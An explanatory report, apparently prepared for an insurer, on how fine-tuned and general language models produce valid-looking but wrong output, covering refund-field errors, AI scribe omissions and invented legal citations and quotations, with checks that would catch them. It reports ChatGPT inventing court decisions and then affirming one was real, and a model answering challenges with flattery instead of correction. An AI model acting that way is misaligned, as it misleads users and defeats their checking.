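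A valid verdict can also come with a poor explanation. The researchers read explanations from three of the judges and rated up to 98% of GPT-4o's as high quality, but only 80% to 86% of Qwen2.5-7B's. The smaller model's explanations were often too general or didn't match its verdict. A handler can catch a mismatch by comparing the "reason" field with the "verdict" field, without opening the claim file.

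### A wrong refund field in flight bookings

Reported cases show that a failure can happen, but not how often. They are still useful to the insurer because they show how an error got past the people using the model and what would have exposed it.

In the case closest to the insurer's own, a developer fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model to turn conversations about flights into JSON. slotloss' *Fixing Fine-Tuned JSON*, the web page of a tool for finding such errors, reports that every output was valid but had the wrong refund policy. According to the page, the model had memorized the more common value of the "refundable" field and no longer inferred it from the conversation.

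The paper behind the page, *Valid JSON, Wrong Answer* (2026), makes a narrower claim, based on fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on two public datasets, one of service dialogues and one of contracts. The training loss over the whole output fell by 44% to 81%. For the refundable field alone, the loss fell by 55% in the smallest model and 3% in the middle one, but rose by 12% in the largest.

A 12% rise in loss does not mean the model was wrong every time. The loss can rise without any verdict changing if the model becomes more certain of the wrong ones. The web page's explanation also fits poorly with its claim, because if 80% of the flights in a test were non-refundable, a model that always wrote "False" would be right 80% of the time. slotloss also advertises a fine-tuning service, which gives it a reason to describe the problem dramatically.

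The underlying problem is still real, and a developer who looks only at average loss could miss it. Suppose 39 of an output's 40 tokens make up the structure and easy fields, and the other is the refund value, which decides whether a customer gets money back. Fine-tuning lowers the loss on each of the 39 tokens from 0.20 to 0.05 but raises the loss on the refund value from 0.60 to 0.67. The average loss falls from 0.21 to about 0.07, so the training curve looks excellent even though the model has become worse at predicting the refund value.

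The researchers found the problem by measuring the loss separately for each kind of field. The insurer could catch it earlier by comparing the fine-tuned model's accuracy on each field with that of the base model and of a rule that always gives the most common value. If 80% of past claims were covered, a fine-tuned model that is right on 80% of verdicts may have learned nothing about the policy.

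*Valid JSON, Wrong Answer* traces the problem to training examples that don't contain the answer. If a conversation never mentions refunds but the example is still labeled "False", the model learns to guess the usual value. The paper's remedy, adding the value "ambiguous" to the schema and relabeling those examples, removed the rise in loss at 32 billion parameters. In the insurer's archive, the equivalent examples are claims that handlers decided after phone calls, and the equivalent label is "refer to handler".

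General models without task-specific fine-tuning have a similar gap between valid and correct output. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% of its responses had every value right. GLM-4.7 produced valid JSON less often (97.2%) but got every value right more often (52.6%).

### Clinical notes that left out symptom duration

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write a structured note. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* cites a Yale study as evidence that these notes often omit important details. The study, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026), involved first-year medical students examining actors who played patients.

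All 104 students wrote a note on their own. Abridge's commercial scribe wrote another from the recording, and 47 of the students revised their own note after reading the scribe's. Trained raters scored the students' notes without knowing which version they were reading.

The scores hardly changed except in the section for the patient's chief complaint, where the number of fully acceptable notes fell from 21 to 16 and the number of unacceptable ones rose from 3 to 7. One of the researchers then read the scribe's notes to find out why. Only 8 of the 47 gave the duration of the symptoms in that section, although the scoring rules required it. Some students had apparently copied the shorter wording.

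The omission was easy to overlook because the notes were well written. Of the 47 students, 39 agreed that the scribe's note had similar useful content to their own and 37 agreed that it was more concise, but 26 also agreed that it left out important details. Checking the notes against a list of required facts, like the one for the insurer's letters, would have revealed the missing durations before any student saw the notes.

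The study supports a narrower claim than the news report suggests. Talwalkar and colleagues didn't score the scribe's notes as a whole, and the duration might have appeared in another section. The fall in chief-complaint scores was on the border of statistical significance (*P* = 0.05), and it was one of ten comparisons, with no correction for the number of tests. The study also doesn't describe how Abridge trained its model, so we can't tell what fine-tuning contributed. The researchers suspect that the scribe's instructions caused the omission, because the scribe left out the same fact so consistently.

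*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a small trial in an outpatient clinic. It compared 18 notes by clinicians with 18 by an ambient listening scribe from the same appointments, scoring each quality out of 5. The scribe's notes scored higher for organization (4.67 against 3.89) and thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94), but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). With so few notes, the difference in accuracy may be due to chance. The scribe's notes also had the higher total score (37.06 out of 40 against 34.6), so a clinic that looked only at totals would not notice any loss of accuracy.

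### Invented court decisions and quotations

The best-known cases involve general assistants, not models fine-tuned for one task. In March 2023, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca filed a brief citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, with plausible names, docket numbers and quotations. Avianca's lawyers found the problem when they couldn't find the decisions. The judge in the case, *Mata v. Avianca*, later ordered the passenger's lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000.

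One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and ChatGPT said it was. This amounts to asking a model for its confidence, and the answer was as unsupported as the citation. A search of a legal database would have exposed the invented decisions before the brief reached the court. Catching a real decision that doesn't support the lawyer's argument would also require someone to read it.

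Invented quotations have reached print in the same way. Axios reports that the New York Times found several made-up or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI changes people's sense of reality. Separately, a reporter who covered AI lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI tool had invented. Both writers knew AI well, but that is not a substitute for checking. Comparing each quotation with a recording or the original text would have caught the errors, and quotation marks show which words to check.

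Challenging the model is a weaker safeguard. Axios describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The model often produced more persuasion, including flattery, instead of a correction. A handler who doubts the burst-pipe verdict should open the plumber's letter before asking the model to defend its answer.

People also check less when nobody counts the errors. In a March 2026 paper that Axios cites, this was the main reason service workers didn't verify AI-generated content. The insurer could slip a few files with known wrong verdicts into each handler's queue and record how many the handler catches.
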